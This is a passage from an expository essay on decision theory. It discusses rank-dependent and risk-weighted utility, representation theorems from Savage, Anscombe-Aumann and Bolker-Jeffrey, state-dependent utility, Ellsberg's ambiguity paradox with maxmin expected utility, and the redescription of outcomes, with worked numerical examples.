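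The neutrality ends when an agent's caution about part of a lottery varies with the rest of it. Baccelli uses the conditional certainty equivalent, the sure sum that could replace one part of a lottery without making the whole better or worse. Tickets 1 to 11 of the mixed lottery form a small lottery of their own, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. People with the Allais preferences value this part at less than $1 million when the other 89 tickets pay $1 million, and at more than $1 million when those tickets pay nothing. For preferences over money that are complete, transitive and continuous, and that favour better chances of larger sums, independence is equivalent to requiring that the conditional certainty equivalent of a part stay the same whatever the rest of the lottery pays. An agent may therefore be as cautious as it likes about a given part of a lottery, but must be equally cautious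 about that part wherever it occurs.

Independence also links different kinds of caution. Under expected utility, anyone who always prefers a gamble's average payoff to the gamble must also dislike every increase in spread. A woman with the first attitude takes $3,200 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. She might still prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,200, although both pay $800 on average and the first is more spread out. Independence rules out this combination, just as it rules out Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices with $3,000 and $4,000. Baccelli points out that other theories separate these attitudes, and that rank-dependent utility is especially flexible about them.

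### Weighting prizes by their rank

The obvious way to give attitudes to risk a function of their own is to transform the probabilities, and in the 1950s psychologists tried transforming the probability of each outcome separately. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, explains that this method fails because it can favour a plainly worse lottery. For example, if we square every probability and count each dollar equally, a coin toss between $100 and $101 scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25. A sure $100 scores 100, although the toss never pays less than $100.

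In 1982 the economist John Quiggin published a better method, now called rank-dependent utility. He transformed the chance of getting a given prize or something better (or, equivalently, that prize or something worse), rather than the chance of getting exactly that prize. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same form, but the probabilities may be the agent's own degrees of belief. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), notes that Buchak presents the theory as a rival account of ideal rationality, whereas economists have mostly used such theories to describe what people do.

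To calculate the value of a lottery, first put its outcomes in order from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. The agent is certain to get at least x₁, so u(x₁) counts in full. Next comes the improvement from x₁ to x₂. The agent gets at least this improvement with probability p₂ + … + pₙ, and a risk function r turns that probability into a weight. The same goes for each further improvement, up to the last, which has probability pₙ:

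REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that the theory therefore permits every preference that expected utility theory permits. If r(p) = p², possible improvements get less weight than their probability, and the agent is cautious. If r(p) = √p, they get more weight than their probability.

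We can also rearrange the formula so that it gives each outcome a weight. With r(p) = p², the worse side of a fair coin has weight 0.75 and the better side 0.25. The agent cares more about what happens if things go badly, but it isn't pessimistic about the coin and would say that each side has a probability of one half.

Wakker, who favours the theory, thinks its main weakness is that these weights can jump. If heads pays $100, raising the tails prize from $99 to $101 cuts the weight on tails from 0.75 to 0.25, because tails now has the larger prize. He thinks a rule with such sudden changes can only be an approximation.

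### Rhoda's choices

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, uses the example of Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². Suppose first that Rhoda values every dollar equally. She then values an even chance of $0 or $100 at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25, as Ruth and Carl do. She values an even chance of $100 or $200 at 100 + 0.25 × 100 = $125, whereas Ruth and Carl, with their square-root function, value it at about $146. Ruth and Carl become less cautious as the sums grow, but Rhoda's caution depends only on the gap between the prizes.

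These two answers do not rule out expected utility, because an agent with a constant Arrow-Pratt measure would also value the second toss at exactly $100 more than the first. Rhoda's preference between two mixtures does rule it out. She is indifferent between $25 and the toss between $0 and $100. If we mix each half and half with a sure $100, the $25 becomes an even chance of $25 or $100, worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = $43.75. The toss becomes a 75 per cent chance of $100, worth 0.75² × 100 = $56.25. She strictly prefers the second mixture, which violates independence.

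Rhoda also avoids Rabin's absurdity. She refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105, which is worth −$100 + 0.25 × $205 = −$48.75 to her, but she accepts an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining any sum above $6,000.

For the Allais choices, suppose instead that her utilities for nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2. Then the four lotteries have these values:

- sure million: 1
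- mixed lottery: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- 11 per cent chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 10 per cent chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

Rhoda has the common preferences. Buchak shows in the published version of *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) that these preferences require r(0.11) − r(0.10) to be smaller than 1 − r(0.99). For Rhoda these differences are 0.0021 and 0.0199, so raising a probability from 99 to 100 per cent counts more than nine times as much as raising it from 10 to 11 per cent.

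Rhoda's choices depend on her utilities as well as her risk function. If every dollar counted equally for her, five million would have utility 5, the mixed lottery would be worth 1.0201, and she would take it over the sure million. The function r(p) = p² also cannot produce the version of the paradox with $3,000 and $4,000, whatever the utilities. The chances in its second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so squaring them divides both weights by sixteen and leaves the order unchanged. Another function that Baccelli mentions, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), does produce it if utility is linear. An 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is then worth about $2,211, less than the sure $3,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth $422 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is worth $402. The claim that the theory accommodates Allais is therefore true of some risk functions and some versions of the paradox,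 and anyone who relies on it should specify which.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a more serious objection. A million dollars is itself a gamble over the lives that someone might lead with it, and Buchak's theory, unlike expected utility theory, can give different answers when we describe a gamble more fully. Suppose that, whatever Rhoda chooses, the rest of her life will go either 5 units of utility better or 5 units worse, with equal probability. The million then no longer guarantees a particular outcome. The mixed lottery is worth about −1.46 and the million −1.50, so she prefers the mixed lottery, and the Allais pattern disappears. An expected utility maximiser would choose the same way with or without this extra luck. Buchak has offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg dispute both in *No escape from Allais* (2019). Anyone who explains a person's caution with a risk function must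 at least say which other risks in that person's life the calculation includes.

### What Buchak's theorem separates

Buchak proves a representation theorem for her rule. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, which are weaker than those of expected utility theory, then the rule reproduces those preferences with some utility function, probability function and risk function. The probability and risk functions are unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

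Each function corresponds to a different feature of the agent's preferences. The probabilities correspond to which events the agent would rather bet on. The utilities correspond to trade-offs between gambles that rank the events in the same order. For example, Rhoda, again with linear utility, is offered gambles on a fair coin that always pay more on heads. She is indifferent between $10 on tails with $100 on heads and nothing on tails with $130 on heads. She is also indifferent between $20 on tails with $100 on heads and $10 on tails with $130 on heads. In both cases the step from $100 to $130 on heads makes up for losing $10 on tails, so the steps from $0 to $10 and from $10 to $20 must be equal in utility. This holds whatever weight she puts on tails, because the weight is the same in both cases. Abdellaoui and colleagues used the same idea to measure the French students' utilities.

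Once we know an agent's utilities, we can work out the risk function from simple gambles. Rhoda finds an even chance of $100 exactly as good as $25, which is a quarter of the way up her utility scale, so r(0.5) = 0.25.

This changes the parcel example, where indifference at a 90 per cent chance gave arrival tomorrow a utility of 0.9. If the agent has Rhoda's risk function, the same indifference gives tomorrow a utility of r(0.9) = 0.81. The agent then minds the delay about twice as much as it would if the VNM utility were correct, and part of its reluctance to gamble comes from the risk function.

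Wakker hopes that utilities separated from attitude to risk in this way will prove to be the same quantity that people use in choices without risk. The close match between the French students' gambles and their judgements supports this, but the weak correlations in later experiments do not. The theorem cannot show whether he is right, because it too uses only preferences between gambles.

### Each theorem assumes its rule

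Kahneman and Tversky found that people's median cash equivalents for a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of $100 were $14, $36 and $78. An analyst who assumes expected utility, with utilities of 0 for nothing and 1 for $100, would attribute these answers to how people value money, and infer that u($14) = 0.05, u($36) = 0.5 and u($78) = 0.95. If the analyst instead assumes rank-dependent utility and that each dollar adds the same value, the same answers reflect people's attitudes to risk, with r(0.05) = 0.14, r(0.5) = 0.36 and r(0.95) = 0.78. Gambles with other prizes could show that one of these interpretations is wrong.

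In other cases, no gamble could distinguish two descriptions of an agent, because both imply exactly the same choices. Richard Pettigrew gives an example, following Zynda, in *Buchak on risk and rationality II*. Suppose an agent ranks options by the sum of p²u², squaring each probability and each utility before multiplying them. Any preferences that fit the expected utility rule also fit this one if we choose a scale with no negative utilities and then replace every probability and utility by its square root. On this strange description, the agent believes to degree 0.71 that a fair coin will land heads, and also to degree 0.71 that it will land tails. Pettigrew concludes that a representation theorem presupposes a rule for combining beliefs and desires. The theorem shows that some beliefs and desires fit the preferences under that rule, but it cannot show that the agent uses the rule or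 ought to.

Pettigrew therefore needs a separate argument for the expected utility rule, and he adapts one from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Its premises are that an agent ought to prefer whichever option it estimates to have more utility, and that its estimate of a quantity ought to be the quantity's expectation. A theorem of de Finetti's supports the second premise. It shows that for any estimates that are not expectations, some set of expectations is closer to the truth in every case. For example, Rhoda values two bets at 25 each, one that pays 100 on heads and one that pays 100 on tails. If we treat these values as estimates, one is wrong by 75 and the other by 25 however the coin lands, so the squared errors add up to 6,250. Estimates of 50 for both bets would reduce that total to 5,000.

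Buchak replies that the value of an option isn't an estimate of what it will yield, although she considers it a disadvantage of her theory that we can't see Rhoda as simply trying to estimate accurately. The reply seems right to me as far as the mathematics goes, because Rhoda can agree that 50 is the best estimate for each bet and still prefer a sure 40.

 She would be rejecting the first premise, that preferences should follow estimates, and de Finetti's theorem does nothing to support that premise.

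### Revising the utilities instead

Pettigrew (2015) accepts all the preferences Buchak permits, but argues that expected utility theory can accommodate them too. He attaches utilities to prizes as parts of particular lotteries, instead of to prizes alone. The revised utility of a prize is its contribution to the lottery's risk-weighted value, divided by the prize's probability. In Rhoda's toss between $0 and $100, the $100 contributes 25 and has a probability of one half, so its revised utility is 50. The ordinary expectation is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25, which equals the lottery's risk-weighted value. Pettigrew counts prizes with equal utility together, which avoids an inconsistency Buchak had found in an earlier version of the idea.

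Buchak objects that the revised numbers make no sense as utilities. In the toss between $100 and $200, for example, the $100 has weight 0.75 and contributes 75, so its revised utility is 150. The $200 contributes 50, so its revised utility is 100, lower than that of the smaller prize. Moving the zero of Rhoda's original scale up to $100 doesn't change her preferences, but the revised utilities become 0 for the $100 and 50 for the $200, so which prize ranks higher depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

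Someone who thinks of utility as mere bookkeeping could accept this, but the revision also gives up what made VNM utilities useful. An observer who has measured the VNM utility of a prize in one lottery can use it to predict choices among other lotteries, whereas a revised utility applies only to the lottery it came from. To calculate the prize's revised utility in another lottery, the observer needs Rhoda's original utilities and her risk function, so the revision still requires the third function.

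### Attitudes to risk as desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that attitudes to risk are not desires for money or other concrete goods, but unlike her, they think these attitudes are still desires. Buchak says the risk function "measures how an agent structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". They answer that a cautious person wants her prospects to have a certain structure, and tries to bring it about by hedging and turning down bets. This meets Buchak's own criterion for a desire, because the person is trying to make the world fit her attitude.

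In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, an agent can desire chances as well as goods. The agent assigns a desirability to "the chance of winning $100 is one half", just as it does to "I have $50". The VNM theory requires the first to be half as desirable as winning $100 for sure, but theirs does not. If a person values every dollar equally but finds the half chance less desirable than $50, she will refuse the gamble because of how she feels about the chance. The theory can also describe a gambler who is neutral about risk in the casino and very cautious about his health, since the desirability of a chance may vary with its probability in one way for money and in another for health. Buchak's theory has a single risk function for money and health.

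The VNM requirement follows from a condition Stefánsson and Bradley call chance neutrality. Under this condition, once an agent knows whether it has got an outcome, it should not care what the chance of that outcome was. They argue that the condition restricts what an agent may value and is not a matter of consistency. For example, someone might think it good that a person had a fair chance of a kidney even though she didn't get it. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, a person can violate independence without inconsistency among her desires.

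This freedom means that the theory predicts little until we know the agent's desires for chances of each kind of good. For instance, the median cash equivalents give only an exchange rate between money and chances of money. As Stefánsson and Bradley say, they do not show the shape of the desire for either.

Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also has an averaging rule. They take their scale of desirability from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory. In that theory, if A and B exclude each other, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is. Stefánsson and Bradley reject averaging over known chances, but they keep it for the agent's own uncertainty.

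## When probabilities are not given: deriving beliefs and utilities together

Most decisions don't come with known probabilities. The walker with the umbrella knew the chance of rain was 60 per cent, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to judge the weather herself. Even with good statistics for the region, she must decide how far to trust them and whether they apply to today. The VNM theorem applies to her choice only once she has settled on probabilities, because its lotteries have known probabilities.

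Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derives both a probability function and a utility function from the agent's preferences, without assuming any probabilities at the start. If those probabilities are the agent's beliefs, anyone who knew all her preferences could work out what she believes as well as what she wants.

### Reading beliefs from bets

Savage describes a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. The agent does not know which state is actual, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, leads to "wet" if it rains and "dry and free" if it does not. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody could choose.

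We can derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. Suppose we offer the mountaineer a choice between a bet that pays $100 if tomorrow is clear and one that pays $100 if it is not. If she picks the first, she presumably thinks clear weather is more likely than not. Savage turned this into a definition, under which an agent considers event E at least as likely as event F if it finds a bet on E at least as good as a bet on F for the same prize.

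The definition works only if such bets reflect nothing except likelihood, and two of Savage's axioms are meant to ensure this. State neutrality requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible. Someone who prefers lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold days violates it. The other axiom requires the agent to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. The same person violates this one if she bets on hot weather to win lemonade and on cold weather to win cocoa, because her bets then reflect her taste in drinks rather than her forecast.

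Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, is the counterpart of independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, the agent's preference between them must stay the same when we replace that shared outcome with another. The choices in Allais's example violate this principle. The principle also ensures that adding the same separate event to both sides of a likelihood comparison doesn't change the comparison. Suppose that at most one of snow, fog and rain can occur. If the mountaineer would rather bet on snow than on fog, she must also prefer a bet on "snow or rain" to a bet on "fog or rain", because both of these bets win if it rains.

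So far this only ranks events by likelihood. To get numbers, Savage assumes that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, and that we can divide the states into events so improbable that changing the outcome in any one of them never reverses a strict preference. Suppose the mountaineer finds bets on any two of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally good. If she prefers a bet on clear weather to a bet on 614 of the sequences, but prefers a bet on 615 of them to the bet on clear weather, her probability for clear weather is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.6. More tosses narrow this range as far as we like.

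Each act now amounts to a lottery with known probabilities, and the VNM construction supplies the utilities. According to Savage's theorem, exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, together with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

### Two other theorems

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way to derive beliefs and utilities together. In their framework, an act assigns each state a lottery with known probabilities, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. If the mountaineer finds a bet that pays $100 in clear weather exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of $100 on the wheel, her probability for clear weather is 0.6. The method works with as few as two states, but it assumes that she already accepts the wheel's probabilities.

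Savage's axioms are also unreasonable when the agent's choice affects which state is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. If the states are the lengths of time she might live, smoking changes their probabilities, and she has good reason to violate the sure-thing principle. An analyst could instead use states that describe how her body would react to smoking. But to choose suitable states, the analyst must already know which ones she believes are independent of her choice, and the theorem was supposed to derive such beliefs.

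Richard Jeffrey's theory, the source of Stefánsson and Bradley's averaging rule, avoids this problem because the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts. For a proposition p that could be true in the ways p₁, p₂ and so on, with P(p₁ | p) as the probability of p₁ if p is true, the rule is:

Des(p) = P(p₁ | p)·Des(p₁) + P(p₂ | p)·Des(p₂) + …

The smoker can therefore use different probabilities for smoking and for quitting. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this rule. Its main axiom requires "p or q" to rank between p and q when p and q exclude each other. Jeffrey admitted that another axiom, impartiality, "is there because we need it". It provides a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q, and also between "p or r" and "q or r" for some better proposition r that excludes both. Then p and q must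 be equally probable, so the agent should stay indifferent when we replace r with any other proposition that excludes both.

Even so, the theorem does not fix the agent's beliefs. Suppose rain and dry weather each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + 0.2d, where d is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. Rain then has probability 0.4 and desirability −1.25, while dry weather has probability 0.6 and desirability 0.83. As long as every original desirability is safely above −5, the new numbers obey Jeffrey's formula and keep all propositions in the same order. The agent's preferences therefore cannot settle whether the agent considers rain and dry weather equally likely.

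The philosopher James Joyce thinks reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine beliefs. He would add conditions on the agent's direct comparisons of likelihood.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What it derives | How far it fixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Every assignment of outcomes to states | Probabilities of events, utilities of outcomes | One probability function; utilities except for zero and unit, if utility does not depend on the state |
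| Anscombe and Aumann | Every assignment of known lotteries to states | The same | The same, with the same condition |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Propositions, including those about acts | Probabilities and desirabilities of propositions | Several probability functions may fit, and may disagree about which event is likelier |

### The same bets from different beliefs

The table's condition about utility is a serious one. Suppose Nora is just as happy to bet on being ill this winter as on staying well, whatever the prizes. On Savage's account, each has probability 1/2 for her. But she may instead think illness has probability 2/3 and value everything half as much when she is ill, which would give her the same betting preferences.

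To write this second description down, take the utility function u from the first, multiply it by 0.75 if she is ill and by 1.5 if she is well. An act that gives her x if she is ill and y if she is well then has the value

2/3 × 0.75·u(x) + 1/3 × 1.5·u(y) = 1/2·u(x) + 1/2·u(y).

The two descriptions give every act the same value, so no bet could distinguish them. An insurer who relied on her bets might conclude that she thinks illness less likely than she does.

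*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general method. If probabilities p fit an agent's preferences, so does any other probability function q that gives no possible state a probability of zero, provided we multiply the utilities in each state by p/q for that state. This leaves every expected utility unchanged, so Nora's bets fit any probability of illness strictly between 0 and 1.

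State neutrality does not rule out multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, because this leaves the ranking of outcomes in that state unchanged. The axiom excludes only utilities that rank outcomes differently in different states, as with the lemonade and the cocoa. The economist Edi Karni therefore calls state-independent utility a convention.

A description with constant utility is simpler, but it isn't always clear what should be constant. In a version of an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, a trader values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between $100 if the central bank holds its interest rate and $100 if the bank raises it. A dollar will be worth one euro if the bank holds and two euros if it raises, so she is also indifferent between €100 if it holds and €200 if it raises. If a dollar is worth the same to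 her in both states, her probability that the bank holds is 1/2. If a euro is worth the same to her in both states, that probability is 2/3. Each description has constant utility in one of the currencies.

Jacques Drèze found that the problem can disappear when the agent has some influence over the state. Suppose Nora can have a free and painless vaccination, and her choices fit probabilities of 1/2 for illness without it and 1/4 with it. With the same scales of 0.75 and 1.5, the probabilities after vaccination would have to be 1/4 ÷ 0.75 = 1/3 for illness and 3/4 ÷ 1.5 = 1/2 for health. These don't add up to 1, so the alternative description fails. Baccelli proves a general version for agents with enough different ways of influencing the state. The proof assumes that the scales are the same for every act, because otherwise the original problem would return for each act separately.

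Nora can't influence the weather or a central bank's decisions. Baccelli argues elsewhere that a complete solution requires the agent's preferences to extend beyond choices. For example, we might ask Nora whether $100 would matter less to her if she were ill than if she were well. She can answer this even though nobody can offer her that choice.

### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

Pettigrew's square-root example, which changes the rule as well as the beliefs, follows one that Lyle Zynda published in 2000. Zynda replaced each probability p with

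b = 9p + 1,

so that certainty scores 10 and impossibility scores 1. Each side of a fair coin scores 5.5, and "heads or tails" scores 10 instead of 11, so these scores are not probabilities. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by the score of the event that leads to it, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. Because b·u − u = 9p·u, an act's value is always nine times its expected utility, and the order of the acts stays the same.

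*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that using these scores changes only the notation, not what the agent believes, and compares this to measuring length. We could assign the number 10² to a two-metre stick and 10³ to a three-metre stick, and multiply the numbers when we lay the sticks end to end. The result, 10⁵, would correspond to five metres, so our theory of length would be the same as before.

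On this account, two descriptions are equivalent if we can independently translate beliefs into beliefs and utilities into utilities, adjusting the rule to match. Zynda's scores meet this condition because we can translate the probabilities without looking at the utilities. Nora's two descriptions don't, because changing her probability of illness requires a matching change in how much she values things when ill. This seems correct, since she could be right about her health on one description and wrong on the other.

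Zynda went further and suggested that only the order of an agent's degrees of belief is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that this would eliminate the difference between thinking one thing slightly more likely than another and thinking it much more likely. That difference helps explain, for example, why people can choose some bets without thinking but take longer to choose between bets on two events that seem nearly equally likely.

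### Do the theorems define belief or justify the rule?

Philosophers have tried to use representation theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities, and to justify maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither.

On definition, they ask whether it is an empirical claim that the theorem's numbers describe our beliefs and desires. If it is, they think the evidence is against it. Belief is linked to emotion and perception as well as to preference, and many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. The weaker claim that the numbers would describe our beliefs if our preferences satisfied the axioms is also hard to support, because people with such preferences are too unlike us for us to learn about them from psychology, and they could have come to those preferences in many ways.

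One could instead stipulate that "belief" and "utility" mean the theorem's numbers. Then people who violate the axioms would have no beliefs in this new sense, and the rule could not guide people who satisfy the axioms, as in Dreier's example of Liz.

The argument for maximising expected utility has the same gap between representation and reality. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, whose beliefs and desires favour drinking the fine whisky in front of him, but who prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences match those of a consistent puritan, they satisfy every axiom, even though he is not doing what his own desires recommend.

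The philosopher David Christensen tries to close the gap with a norm, that one ought to prefer staking a prize on whichever event one is more confident of. But this connects preferences only with the order of one's beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which gives heads a score of 0 and a contradiction a score of −1. These scores keep the order, so an agent that had them as degrees of belief would also obey Christensen's norm. (Dutch book arguments, which appeal to sure losses from bets, are a separate defence of probabilistic belief.)

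An economist who takes preferences to be choices can accept most of this. On this revealed-preference reading, the numbers summarise choices, so it doesn't matter whether they match an inner state. Nora is a bigger problem for this reading than Holmes or Jones. Her bets fit both a probability of 1/2 and a probability of 2/3, and if choices are the only evidence, nothing else can decide between them. The economist can adopt constant utility as a convention, but should not present the resulting probability as a discovery about what Nora thinks.

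Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever state plays the role of a belief, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes that role as a relation to evidence as well as behaviour. If Nora's doctor told her that the chance of illness was 2/3, and she had no reason to doubt it, that is evidence that her degree of belief is 2/3, however she bets. A functionalist can also doubt whether Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs if they guide nothing he does. Functionalists can therefore treat preferences as good evidence about beliefs, but they must admit that preferences are not the only evidence. Their reply also does not resolve Jones's case, because a state can play its normal role in general and still fail to guide him on one occasion.

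Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely separated measuring belief and desire from justifying claims about how rational people combine them. The theorems look more useful when these problems are separated. If we already have independent reason to think that an agent combines its beliefs and desires by the expected utility rule, and that its utilities don't depend on the state, Savage's theorem provides a way to measure the agent's beliefs and desires.

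### Ellsberg's urn

Nora's bets fit more than one probability function, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described preferences that fit none. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60) | Yellow (60 minus the black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
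| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". If they maximise expected utility and would rather have $100 than nothing, the first preference means that

P(red) > P(black).

The second means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves

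P(black) > P(red).

The two preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn. Allais's choices violate it too, but a risk function like Rhoda's cannot accommodate the two preferences here. If r is increasing, r(P(red)) > r(P(black)) still requires red to be more probable than black, and the other preference still requires the opposite. Letting the value of $100 depend on the colour does not help either, because each colour would still add a fixed amount to the value of any bet that pays on it.

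People with these preferences can point out that the chance of red is known to be 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is known to be 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. They are averse to ambiguity, which is uncertainty without given probabilities.

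### A theorem for ambiguity aversion

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved a representation theorem for agents of this kind. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, uses a set C of probability functions instead of a single one. The agent calculates the expected utility of an act f with each function in the set, and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

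Suppose that C contains every probability function that gives red 1/3, and set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The bet on red is then worth 1/3, the bet on black 0, the bet on "red or yellow" 1/3, and the bet on "black or yellow" 2/3. These values match Ellsberg's preferences. A less pessimistic agent can have the same two preferences. If C is limited to functions that give black a probability between 1/4 and 5/12, the four values, in the same order, are 1/3, 1/4, 7/12 and 2/3.

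Gilboa and Schmeidler work in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. Hill (2019) notes in *Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* that imprecise beliefs show up in this framework as violations of independence if the agent's preferences are complete. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and still requires an act to be at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. But it requires independence only for mixtures with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.

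It also adds an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts must be at least as good as either. For example, an agent could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. This gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, because each of the 60 black or yellow balls wins half the time. The most pessimistic agent values each bet at 0 and the coin toss at 1/3. An agent that satisfied full independence and was indifferent between the two bets would also have to be indifferent between either bet and the toss.

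An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, and the agent is not indifferent between everything, if and only if the maxmin rule fits the preferences with some non-constant utility function and some set of probabilities. Only one such set is closed and contains every average of its members, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

The uniqueness again depends on the decision rule. Suppose another agent considers every mixture of black and yellow the urn could contain, but values an act at three quarters of its lowest expected utility plus a quarter of its highest. Among bets on this urn, its choices are exactly those of a maxmin agent whose probabilities for black run from 1/6 to 1/2. We can't tell from the choices alone whether an agent has the wider range of beliefs with some optimism or the narrower range with none. Baccelli warns that sets of probabilities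 derived from choices seem to mix beliefs with attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty.

In another way, ambiguity aversion makes beliefs easier to identify. A maxmin agent in effect uses different probabilities for different acts, because the worst case for a bet on black is not the worst case for a bet on yellow. Nora's probabilities also varied with her acts once she could get vaccinated. Baccelli shows that, under the same assumptions as before, a varied enough set of probabilities rules out every alternative representation with state-dependent utility, even though the agent cannot influence the state.

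### An agent that already knows the state

Savage calls an event null if the agent never cares what its acts would lead to in that event. If the agent is certain that state s is actual, every event that excludes s is null. The agent then ranks acts only by their outcomes in s, and the expected utility of an act f is u(f(s)).

Strictly speaking, Savage's theorem does not apply to such an agent, because no partition of the states splits s into less probable parts. Only the ordinal theorem applies, and it gives a ranking of outcomes, as with Shah's perfect predictor. The probabilities add nothing to this ranking, since they only reflect the agent's certainty.

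In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, an agent that knew the weather but not where the roulette wheel would stop could still have cardinal utilities, because it would still face gambles on the wheel. If it could predict the wheel too, it would have only a ranking of outcomes. Jeffrey's theory leaves out propositions that the agent considers impossible, so an agent certain of everything, including its own next act, would have no alternatives left to rank.

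A very small amount of uncertainty changes this. If the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to some other state, it may accept a slightly worse outcome in s in exchange for a much better one in the other state, and the trades it accepts reveal something about how far apart its utilities are.

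## Deciding what counts as an outcome

Someone who prefers lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold ones violates Savage's axiom of state neutrality if the outcomes are "lemonade" and "cocoa". An analyst can remove the violation, with no change in her preferences, by describing the outcomes as "a drink that suits the weather" and "a drink that doesn't", because she prefers a suitable drink in every state.

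All the theorems take a list of outcomes as given. An outcome should include every detail that matters to the agent, but an observer often has to work out what matters from the same choices used to test the axioms. With enough freedom to add detail, the observer can make almost any choices satisfy the axioms.

### A cycle that disappears

In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. No utility function for the three outcomes fits this cycle. Maurice explains that sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured rather than cowardly.

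Suppose we count staying at home when Rome was on offer as a different outcome from staying at home when mountaineering was on offer. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. home, when Rome was on offer
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when mountaineering was on offer

The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his choices.

Splitting outcomes in this way can remove any cycle, whether or not the agent has a sensible explanation for it. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, who buys car shares and wants only a good return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If we split Fiat into two outcomes, depending on what else was on offer, Herb's preferences are transitive, just like Maurice's.

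The choices also don't show which outcome to split. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) adds a traveller named Mauricette, who chooses exactly as Maurice does. She likes skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. To describe her preferences, we have to split Rome into two outcomes and keep home as one. A quiet weekend at home can be the best outcome for Maurice, but for Mauricette it is always worse than skiing.

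### Writing regret into the outcome

The same method works for independence, using regret instead of cowardice. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of choices, most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

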